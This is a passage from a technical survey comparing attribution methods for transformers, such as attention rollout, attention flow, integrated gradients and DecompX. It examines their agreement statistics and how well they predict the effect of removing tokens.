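| The second token's score is −0.30 | Yes | 100% | 0.64 | 0.44 |

A reader would draw the same conclusion from the first version of B as from A, but this version has the lowest $\tau$ because 28 of the 45 pairs are among the eight nearly equal tokens. In the second version, a different token is the most important, yet $\tau$ hardly changes. Feature agreement doesn't reflect any of the three differences.

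*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) warns that the order of the lowest-ranked tokens adds noise to $\tau$ and often makes it misleading. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends Pearson correlation for the same reason. But if two methods both give one separator token a huge score, their Pearson correlation can be close to 1 even though they disagree about every word.

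The overlap between two methods' top $k$ tokens depends on $k$. Two random rankings of $n$ tokens share a fraction $k/n$ of their top $k$ on average, so in a 25-token sentence chance gives 20% overlap with $k=5$ and 80% with $k=20$. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) therefore uses the scores to determine $k$, which improves agreement mainly for integrated gradients and gradient × input. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) refines this by counting peaks, tokens that score higher than their neighbours and above the sentence's average. A run of adjacent high scores then counts as one signal, so it can't raise agreement by inflating $k$.

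Rollout and flow scores are never negative, so their signs conflict with integrated gradients whenever it gives a token a negative score. Anyone comparing rankings also has to decide whether a score of −0.5 is the second-largest contribution or the smallest. Ferreira and colleagues take absolute values before comparing methods, so they treat a word that counts strongly against a prediction as important.

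### Rollout against attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema ran rollout and flow on identical edge weights, so any disagreement comes from the combining rule. After one layer the scores are the same, because only one edge connects a given output position to each input token. The scores can differ from the second layer on.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" compares rollout and flow on two sentences in which BERT has to fill in "his" or "her". For "The author talked to Sara about … book", it compares how strongly the gap draws on "author" and on "Sara", and both rollout and flow agree with the pronoun that BERT prefers. For "Mary convinced John of … love", only flow agrees.

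The rules disagree here about which of two tokens ranks higher, but this doesn't prove that flow was right. The test assumes that BERT relies most on the person the pronoun refers to. BERT could also predict "his" by ruling out Sara, in which case "Sara" should get a high score.

In two examples from Abnar and Zuidema's verb-prediction model, the rules mostly agreed. For a sentence about an "article" on large "systems", both rules gave fairly high scores to the subject and to the misleading second noun. For a sentence the model got wrong, both gave a fairly high score to a noun that wasn't the verb's subject. Abnar and Zuidema picked these sentences as illustrations, so finding one conflict among a handful of examples doesn't show how often the rules disagree.

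They also compared each rule with input gradients, but didn't compare the rules with each other. In the verb model, the average rank correlation with gradients was 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. In DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, the averages on film reviews from SST-2 were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

If two rankings of one sentence have correlations of 0.54 and 0.61 with a third, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.34 to almost 1. Rollout and flow could therefore disagree substantially despite these similar numbers, and only a direct comparison would show how similar they are.

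### Published tables for DistilBERT

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) report the largest set of agreement figures that includes rollout and flow. They trained DistilBERT three times on each of five datasets and explained 500 predictions per model. Besides integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, they used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many partly masked inputs, and two approximations of Shapley values, Grad-SHAP (based on integrated gradients) and Deep-SHAP (based on DeepLIFT). The table gives average values of Kendall's $\tau$ for three of the datasets. SNLI, like MNLI, is a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

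| Methods compared | SST-2 | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout and integrated gradients | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Flow and integrated gradients | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Rollout and DeepLIFT | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Flow and DeepLIFT | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Leaving ties aside, a $\tau$ between 0.05 and 0.19 means that rollout and integrated gradients rank 41% to 47% of token pairs in opposite orders, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. On SST-2, $\tau$ varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.17, close to the 0.16 expected from unrelated rankings of 20 tokens.

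In the last row, Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients have a $\tau$ of only about 0.4 to 0.5, even though the two methods are closely related. It was therefore unrealistic to expect a value near 1 in this experiment, but 0.05 is low even compared with that range.

For IMDb, a set of longer film reviews, rollout and integrated gradients had a $\tau$ of 0.18. Neely and colleagues couldn't compute flow there because the texts were too long. For pairs of questions from Quora, rollout's $\tau$ with integrated gradients was 0.06. The published Quora values for flow, 0.24 with integrated gradients and 0.04 with DeepLIFT, look swapped. Grad-SHAP is based on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT, and on the other datasets flow's $\tau$ with each is close to its $\tau$ with the method it is based on. On Quora, however, flow's $\tau$ is 0.02 with Grad-SHAP and 0.23 with Deep-SHAP.

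Rollout agrees with other methods at least as well as they agree with one another. In an earlier workshop version, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), rollout's average $\tau$ with the five other methods was 0.17. Those five averaged 0.11 with one another, excluding pairs where one method is based on the other. Low agreement with integrated gradients is therefore weak evidence against rollout.

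Flow also had low agreement with the two Shapley approximations, with an average $\tau$ of about 0.13 across the published values. The workshop paper's text gives 0.17, which doesn't match its table. Some researchers defend all three methods as Shapley values, but the methods use different payoffs, so their results need not agree.

Noise among unimportant tokens explains some of the disagreement. For one SST-2 sentence, Neely and colleagues found an average $\tau$ of only 0.01 across all methods, although nearly every method highlighted the word "technically". The average was 0.05 for an MNLI example where the methods highlighted different words, so $\tau$ barely distinguishes the two cases. However, Pearson correlations gave similar results overall, so the low values probably don't come only from near-ties.

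How much two methods disagree also depends on the model. Neely and colleagues repeated the comparison on a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads the text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. On SST-2, the $\tau$ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. On SNLI, the gap was smaller, with 0.25 for the BiLSTM and 0.10 for DistilBERT.

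Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention-based explanations by their agreement with other methods. Without a known correct ranking, a correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar, and several different rankings might each capture part of what the model does. This argument is persuasive, but their alternative, asking people whether an explanation matches their intuition, is weaker because a model can rely on words that no person would choose.

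*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares rollout and integrated gradients by eye on another DistilBERT sentiment classifier and gives no rate of disagreement. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while rollout often gave more weight to the CLS token, punctuation and common function words.

Part of the emphasis on CLS comes from how rollout is calculated. Even if every position attended equally to 20 tokens in all six layers, giving half the weight to the skip connection would raise the CLS token's score about a third above the others. Comparing top tokens could therefore show frequent conflicts that disappear when the special tokens are left out.

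### A shared top six and unrelated rankings

In models that predict age from 72 measurements, Biccari and colleagues found that rollout and expected gradients agreed much more on the top-ranked measurements than on the whole ranking. Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case 256 people from the test set. They trained each model from three random starting points.

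The two methods shared two to five of their top six measurements in individual runs. The average overlap at each depth was between 0.50 and 0.78, compared with about 0.08 expected for two random rankings. But the rank correlation over all 72 measurements was close to zero at every depth.

These results are compatible because the top six measurements have little influence on a correlation over all 72. If two rankings share four of their top six and are otherwise unrelated, the expected rank correlation is only about 0.15. Such rankings would agree substantially on the most important measurements but show almost no agreement on which ones to discard as least important.

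Near-ties probably contribute to the disagreement, since the rollout scores in these models were fairly even. But they can't fully explain it. Rollout rankings from models with different starting points correlated at about 0.65 to 0.80, so much of their order is reproducible. Rollout rankings of two different models agree far better than rollout and expected-gradient rankings of the same model. The expected-gradient rankings were even more stable across starting points.

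Biccari and colleagues also ranked the measurements with principal component analysis, which uses only how they vary in the data, not the model. On average, about two of the top six measurements in this ranking were also in the top six for expected gradients, so an overlap above chance doesn't prove that both rankings reflect the model's computation. On a second dataset of 18 features, which they generated with ChatGPT, rollout and expected gradients had moderate positive correlations at several depths.

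The overlap at the top is also sensitive to the choice of six as the cutoff, and all the real data came from one medical cohort. The result is a useful warning about measures of agreement, but it isn't an estimate of how often the rules disagree in transformers generally.

### When the layer score changes along with the rule

Rollout and integrated gradients differ in the layer score as well as the combining rule. The disagreement in the DistilBERT tables and the age models could therefore come from the combining rule, from which parts of the model each method covers, or from both.

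The running example has the same problem on a small scale. Its three different rankings came from two sets of edge weights, because rollout and flow included the skip connection and the layer sum used attention alone. Applying each rule to both sets gives:

| Edge weights | Rollout | Attention flow | Layer sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | b, a, c | b, a, c | a, c, b |
| Attention averaged with the identity | c, a, b | c, b, a | c, a, b |

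Whether two rules disagree can depend on which layer score they share. Rollout agrees with flow when the score uses attention alone, but with the layer sum when it also includes the skip connection. In each case, the third rule differs. Changing the edge weights completely reverses rollout's ranking, but no change of rule within a row reverses a ranking completely.

The layer score can matter just as much on real models. Modarressi and colleagues found this in the *GlobEnc* experiments when they changed only the edge weights.

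The experiments by Ferreira and colleagues can partly separate the two influences, because ALTI keeps rollout's matrix product and DecompX doesn't. The table shows the agreement with human-marked words on SST-2 alongside the results for 50 Yelp business reviews, a kind of text the classifiers hadn't seen in training. A random order would score 50 on average.

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
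| Rollout | 27.9 | 37.1 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 66.2 |
| DecompX, without the classification head | 57.5 | 60.3 |

ALTI produces a gap of about 30 points while still multiplying matrices, so the gap of 23 to 30 points between rollout and DecompX may not come from the vector decomposition. Moving from ALTI to DecompX lowers agreement by 1.5 points on SST-2 and about 6 on Yelp, but this step changes more than the rule, because DecompX also includes the MLPs.

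ALTI and DecompX can agree similarly well with people and still rank the tokens differently. If people marked four words in a review, one method could rank two of them highest while the other ranked the remaining two highest, and both would get the same score.

None of the studies cited here applies all four families of rules to the same layer scores, so we can't use them to estimate how often, overall, the rule alone causes disagreement. Such a comparison can't include all four families. Rollout, flow and layer sums can all use the same table of non-negative contributions, such as ALTI's, but a vector decomposition needs the vectors themselves, and end-to-end integrated gradients doesn't use layer scores.

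An experiment could still test each of the first three rules with the same several kinds of edge weights on one model, and report the top token, the overlap and the rank correlation separately. For integrated gradients, the closest equivalent would be comparing end-to-end integration with a layer-by-layer version that uses matching baselines.

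## Which rule best predicts the effect of removing tokens

Researchers also test attribution methods by removing tokens and measuring how the model's output changes, because agreement between methods can't show which is right. If a word matters to a prediction, removing it should change the prediction. When rollout and attention flow use the same edge weights, they predict these changes about equally well. Methods that also use the value vectors or the predicted class usually do better than both. Otherwise, the ranking depends on the dataset, what replaces the removed tokens and how researchers summarise the results.

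### Three kinds of test

Blank-out, which Abnar and Zuidema used on their verb model, replaces one token at a time with UNK, the symbol for an unknown word. A method does well if its scores rank the tokens in the same order as the resulting changes in the correct class's probability.

AOPC, short for area over the perturbation curve, removes many tokens together. It masks the $k$% of tokens with the highest scores and measures how far the probability of the originally predicted class $\hat y$ falls, averaged over $N$ texts:

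$$\text{AOPC}(k)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[p(\hat y\mid x_i)-p(\hat y\mid \tilde x_i^{(k)})\Bigr]$$

Here $\tilde x_i^{(k)}$ is the masked version of text $x_i$. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht average the result over nine values of $k$, from 10% to 90%. A higher AOPC is better because it means the prediction depended on the tokens the method ranked highest. They also mask the lowest-scored tokens, and then a lower AOPC is better.

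A third test compares the scores with gradients, without removing any tokens. Gradients measure the effect of very small changes to the input, so agreement with them is only indirect evidence about the effect of removing a whole token.

### The same edges with different rules

Abnar and Zuidema's experiments from 2020 compare rollout and flow cleanly, because both rules used the same edge weights. The table gives average rank correlations for the last layer of the six-layer verb model and of DistilBERT:

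| Test | Attention alone | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out, verb model | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients, verb model | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gradients, DistilBERT on SST-2 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The blank-out results support combining the layers less strongly than they seem to, because the CLS token's attention in the first layer alone had a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out, almost as high as either rule reached after six layers. Its correlation with gradients was 0.53, about the same as rollout's, and only flow's was clearly higher.

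The CLS token also has a large effect on these figures. After a single layer, rollout and flow have only averaged the attention matrix with the identity, yet both have a correlation of just 0.32 with blank-out. In the CLS row, this averaging halves every score and then adds one half to the CLS token's own. The other tokens stay in the same order, so the whole fall from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from CLS moving up the ranking. Leaving CLS out of the comparison might noticeably change the results for the later layers too.

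Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable than rollout. Its biggest lead under blank-out is in the third layer, where it scores 0.70 and rollout scores 0.51. However, third-layer scores describe what the CLS position holds at that layer, while blank-out measures the final prediction, so it isn't clear that the two should match. They should match in the last layer, but the rules are tied there. The DistilBERT results come from 100 sentences and have a standard error of about 0.02, so the 0.01 gap between the rules on that model could easily be chance.

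In the *GlobEnc* experiments, most of the gain from multiplying the layers came early. With edges that include both normalisation steps, the sixth layer of BERT-base alone had a correlation of 0.29 with gradient × input on SST-2. Multiplying the first six layers raised this to 0.74, close to the 0.77 for all twelve. *GlobEnc* interprets this early plateau as a sign that BERT identifies the decisive tokens in its first few layers. Multiplication itself may also contribute to the plateau, because once the rows of a rollout are similar, averaging them again in the next layer barely changes them.

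### Carrying vectors instead of multiplying numbers

In 2023, Modarressi and colleagues compared DecompX, which carries a separate vector for each token through the layers, with methods that reduce each layer to a table of numbers. They used BERT-base on four tasks, including QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table gives AOPC averaged over all masking rates:

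| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with MLPs | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX beat the best of the other methods by 0.07 to 0.21. When the model kept only the 10% of tokens that each method ranked highest, its accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.9% by 2.6 points with DecompX, 7.3 points with the next best vector-based method, and 15.6 points with the best gradient-based method.

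Part of this lead comes from scoring tokens for a specific class, which has little to do with how a method combines layers. If a model rates a review as positive despite the word "dull", masking that word makes the model more confident, so a good ranking should put it last. DecompX can do this because it gives the word a negative score, whereas GlobEnc and ALTI have no negative scores. Modarressi and colleagues used the length of each token's vector for integrated gradients, which removes the signs from that method too. Leaving the classification head out of DecompX lowered its AOPC more than leaving out the MLPs or the biases.

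Comparing DecompX without the classification head to GlobEnc with the MLPs added comes closer to isolating the combining rule, because these two methods cover nearly the same parts of the model. GlobEnc turns the vectors into numbers in every layer and multiplies the resulting tables, while this version of DecompX keeps the vectors and takes their lengths once, at the end. DecompX still had the higher AOPC, and even without the MLPs and biases, DecompX beat the original GlobEnc. So the information that rollout discards between layers seems to matter for the prediction, at least in BERT.

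Results are mixed on whether rollout's matrix product or path integration better predicts the effect of removing tokens. ALTI, which uses the product, beat integrated gradients on SST-2 and HateXplain but lost on MNLI and QNLI. Besides the missing signs, integrated gradients was handicapped here by the step size Modarressi and colleagues used, which was 0.1, or about ten points along the line.

### Five datasets and a changing order

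In 2025, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested rollout, flow and integrated gradients on BERT classifiers for five datasets. Three contain film, business or product reviews besides SST-2, and AG News contains news articles to sort by topic. The last column gives AGF, their version of flow with attention × gradient as capacities. All values are AOPC for masking the highest-scored tokens:

| Dataset | Rollout | Attention flow | Integrated gradients | AGF |
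|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.401 | 0.427 |
| IMDb | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.350 | 0.498 |
| Yelp | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| Amazon | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.434 | 0.439 |
| AG News | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.393 | 0.398 |

On four datasets, integrated gradients did best of the first three methods and rollout did worst. On IMDb, rollout came first and flow last. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because Azarkhalili and Libbrecht leave the skip connections out of their flow graph and don't say whether their rollout includes them.

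Masking the lowest-scored tokens changes the picture for IMDb. Rollout then has an AOPC of 0.123, compared with 0.061 for flow and 0.026 for integrated gradients, so it more often puts important tokens near the bottom of its ranking. Subtracting this value from the one for the highest-scored tokens gives:

| Dataset | Rollout | Attention flow | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.101 | 0.172 | 0.251 |
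| IMDb | 0.231 | 0.252 | 0.324 |
| Yelp | 0.091 | 0.245 | 0.279 |
| AG News | 0.132 | 0.246 | 0.341 |

The rules now rank in the same order on all four datasets. Amazon is missing because its published flow values for masking the lowest-scored tokens repeat those for the highest-scored ones. A single AOPC figure covers only one end of the token ranking, so it exaggerates how much the order of the rules depends on the dataset.

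Measuring accuracy instead of probability changes the ranking again. Lower accuracy after masking is better here, and integrated gradients came last on both datasets. On Amazon, it had the highest AOPC of the three, but masking its top tokens left the model's accuracy at 74%, compared with 73% for rollout and 71% for flow. On AG News, accuracy was 68%, compared with 63% and 62% for the other two. Accuracy changes only when the model switches to another class, while AOPC also counts a fall in the predicted class's probability from 99% to 60%. Both measures are reasonable, and a small lead on one isn't strong evidence for a method.

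Changing flow's edges to attention × gradient (AGF) raised its AOPC on every dataset, by 0.185 on IMDb and by 0.03 to 0.06 elsewhere. Class-specific edges probably help for the same reason that the classification head helps DecompX. But they don't explain all of AGF's advantage, because AGF also beat TransAtt, by 0.143 on IMDb and by 0.018 to 0.064 on the other datasets. TransAtt is an earlier method from Chefer and colleagues that multiplies class-specific edges across layers. The comparison suggests that flow works better than multiplication, but it isn't a direct test, because TransAtt builds its edges from propagated relevance rather than plain attention weights.

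### Leaving out the early layers

For image models, Mehri and colleagues found in 2024 that adding up layers can work better than multiplying them. Their rule, PLUS, explains the model several times. It first treats the image patches as the input, then the hidden states that enter the next layer, and so on to the top. If $f_\ell$ is the part of the model from layer $\ell$ upwards, $x_\ell$ the hidden states that enter it and $\mathcal A$ any attribution method, the combined score is

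$$\text{PLUS}(x)=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\mathcal A(f_\ell)(x_\ell)$$

SkipPLUS starts the sum at the middle layer. In a 12-layer model, it adds six sets of scores and leaves out the six that start at lower layers.

Mehri and colleagues tested both sums on three vision transformers, two trained to classify photographs and one to find abnormalities in bone X-rays. They removed patches in order from highest score to lowest, and also added patches to an empty image in the same order. Both sums did better than the rollout versions of GlobEnc, ALTI and plain attention. DecompX with SkipPLUS was the best method overall, but when patches were added on one of the photograph models, it was close behind a sum over attention, gradients and hidden states.

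This seems to count against the idea that a rule should follow information all the way to the input. Like other layer sums, PLUS credits some content to the wrong patch and counts some of it more than once. Yet DecompX, which avoids both problems, gave noisy maps when it started from the lowest layers and clearer ones when it started higher up. One possible reason is that positions in these models still hold mostly local information halfway through, so stopping there loses little and avoids errors that build up over the lower layers.

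Mehri and colleagues chose to start at the middle layer based on experiments with different starting points rather than on theory. They suggest text transformers as future work. Starting at the middle layer might work less well for a sentence in which one word changes the meaning of another in an early layer, as "not" does with "good".

### What replaces a removed token

Reviews with most of their words removed are unlike the complete reviews the classifier was trained on. Its prediction may therefore change because the input is unusual rather than because a particular word is missing.

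Modarressi and colleagues try to reduce this problem by replacing words with BERT's mask token instead of deleting them, since BERT's pretraining included masked text. This helps only partly, because pretraining hides about 15% of the tokens while AOPC tests may mask 90%, and fine-tuning as a classifier normally uses complete text.

Vision transformers can process any number of patches, so Mehri and colleagues leave the removed patches out of the input and keep the position information of the rest. This is neater than painting over part of the picture. Their results suggest that the models cope well with missing patches. Even when patches were added in random order, the models soon recognised the object. This is harder to do with text, since deleting words can change the grammar of what remains.

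Another reply is that every method faces the same strange inputs, so a comparison between them is still fair. Experiments from May 2026 count against this. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia and colleagues trained four classifiers to recognise defect patterns on maps of silicon wafers. They explained a small vision transformer with rollout and the other three models with Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's image features by the gradient of the class score. They then removed pixels from the highest-scored down and measured the average probability of the predicted class along the way. Lower values are better:

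| Explanation and model | Pixels replaced by zeros | Pixels replaced by a blurred version |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout on ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Rollout fell from a clear first place to second from last when only the replacement changed. Jia and colleagues argue that zeros are better for wafer maps because zero means background, so the replacement removes the defect. Blurring a compact defect may leave enough of it for the model to recognise. This is a good reason to prefer zeros on this dataset, but photographs and sentences often have no equally natural way to represent absence.

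Each row pairs a different model with its explanation, so the table can't show that rollout is better than Grad-CAM. A model whose confidence drops sharply when any pixels are removed would get a good score even with a poor explanation. Jia and colleagues also applied RISE to all four models. RISE hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and gives high scores to the pixels that were visible when the model was confident. On the same vision transformer it scored 0.093, much better than rollout's 0.221. But it had an advantage because it hides pixels by setting them to zero, just as the test does.

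On a second dataset, photographs of manufactured products, rollout had the worst result of the four pairs, at 0.770. But its map overlapped more with the actual defects than the Grad-CAM maps did (0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141, where 1 is a perfect match). Jia and colleagues trained each model only once here and call the study exploratory. Still, it's a useful example of an explanation that locates defects better than others but does worse on a removal test.

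### Redundant tokens

Removing one token at a time can miss the importance of words that give the model the same information. If a review calls a film "superb" and "magnificent", either word may be enough for the model's prediction, so removing only one of them doesn't change it.

AOPC can detect such pairs because it masks several tokens together, and this means that the two tests may favour different rankings. Suppose that a model's confidence is 1.0 for a text with three tokens. It loses 0.5 if both a and b are missing, but nothing if only one of them is, and it loses 0.1 if c is missing. Blank-out gives a and b a score of 0 and c a score of 0.1. The table gives the total fall in confidence as the tokens disappear:

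| Order of masking | After one token | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| c, a, b (blank-out's ranking) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.27 |

A method that matched blank-out perfectly would score worse on AOPC than one that ranked c last. Neither ranking is wrong, because blank-out measures what each token adds when all the others are present, while AOPC measures how quickly the prediction's probability falls as tokens are removed in ranked order.

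*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) deals with redundancy by suppressing similar tokens together. AtMan leaves the input unchanged. For each token, it multiplies the attention scores for that position by 0.1 in every layer and head, before the softmax, and measures how much less likely the model's output becomes. In a picture of a panda, suppressing one patch may have little effect because the neighbouring patches also show the panda. AtMan therefore also suppresses patches whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the chosen one, with the strongest suppression for the most similar patches.

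This seems sensible for images, but similar embeddings don't always mean redundant information. Words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts. The suppression step can also increase attention to the token it is meant to suppress, because multiplying a negative attention score by 0.1 brings it closer to zero. For two tokens with scores of 0 and −2, suppressing the second raises its attention weight from 0.12 to 0.45.

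Deiseroth and colleagues tried rollout on GPT-J, a left-to-right language model with 6 billion parameters, and on a related model for images and text. They left it out of their main comparison because they considered it a failure. They say that rollout, LIME and SHAP were either too slow or gave poor results. For rollout, poor results are the more likely reason, since they describe it as efficient but prone to highlighting irrelevant tokens. In a test of whether methods could find the answer to a question in a passage, AtMan had a mean average precision of 73.7, compared with 72.7 for TransAtt, which uses class-specific edges, and 49.5 for integrated gradients. These scores compare the methods with human labels, so they don't test the effect of removing tokens.

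In Lan and colleagues' masking test with Llama 3.1-8B, AtMan did slightly worse than rollout, even though it directly measures the effect of suppressing tokens. Weakening attention to a position differs from removing a word, and adding up effects measured one token at a time doesn't necessarily predict the effect of removing many.

### Gradients as the reference

Testing a method by its agreement with gradients avoids strange inputs and needs only one backward pass. But it favours methods that resemble gradients, even where gradients are misleading, as when a review contains so much praise that the model's output has levelled off.

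GlobEnc shows how little such agreement can prove. In 2022, its developers presented its high correlation with gradient × input as evidence of faithfulness. In their later masking test on SST-2, the two methods had almost the same AOPC, but both were well below ALTI and DecompX, so GlobEnc had apparently matched a mediocre reference.

The correlation may also depend on which gradient is used for comparison. Rollout that gives the skip connection a fixed weight of one half had a correlation of 0.13 with gradients on SST-2 in Abnar and Zuidema's experiments and −0.24 in *GlobEnc*. Abnar and Zuidema used DistilBERT and plain gradients, while *GlobEnc* used BERT-base and gradient × input, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the gradient.

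In the verb model, rollout and flow did better than the last layer's attention whether the reference was gradients or blank-out. This supports the test, because a result that holds for two such different references is less likely to be an artefact of either one. Which of the two rules did better depended on the reference, since flow led by 0.07 with gradients and trailed by 0.01 with blank-out.
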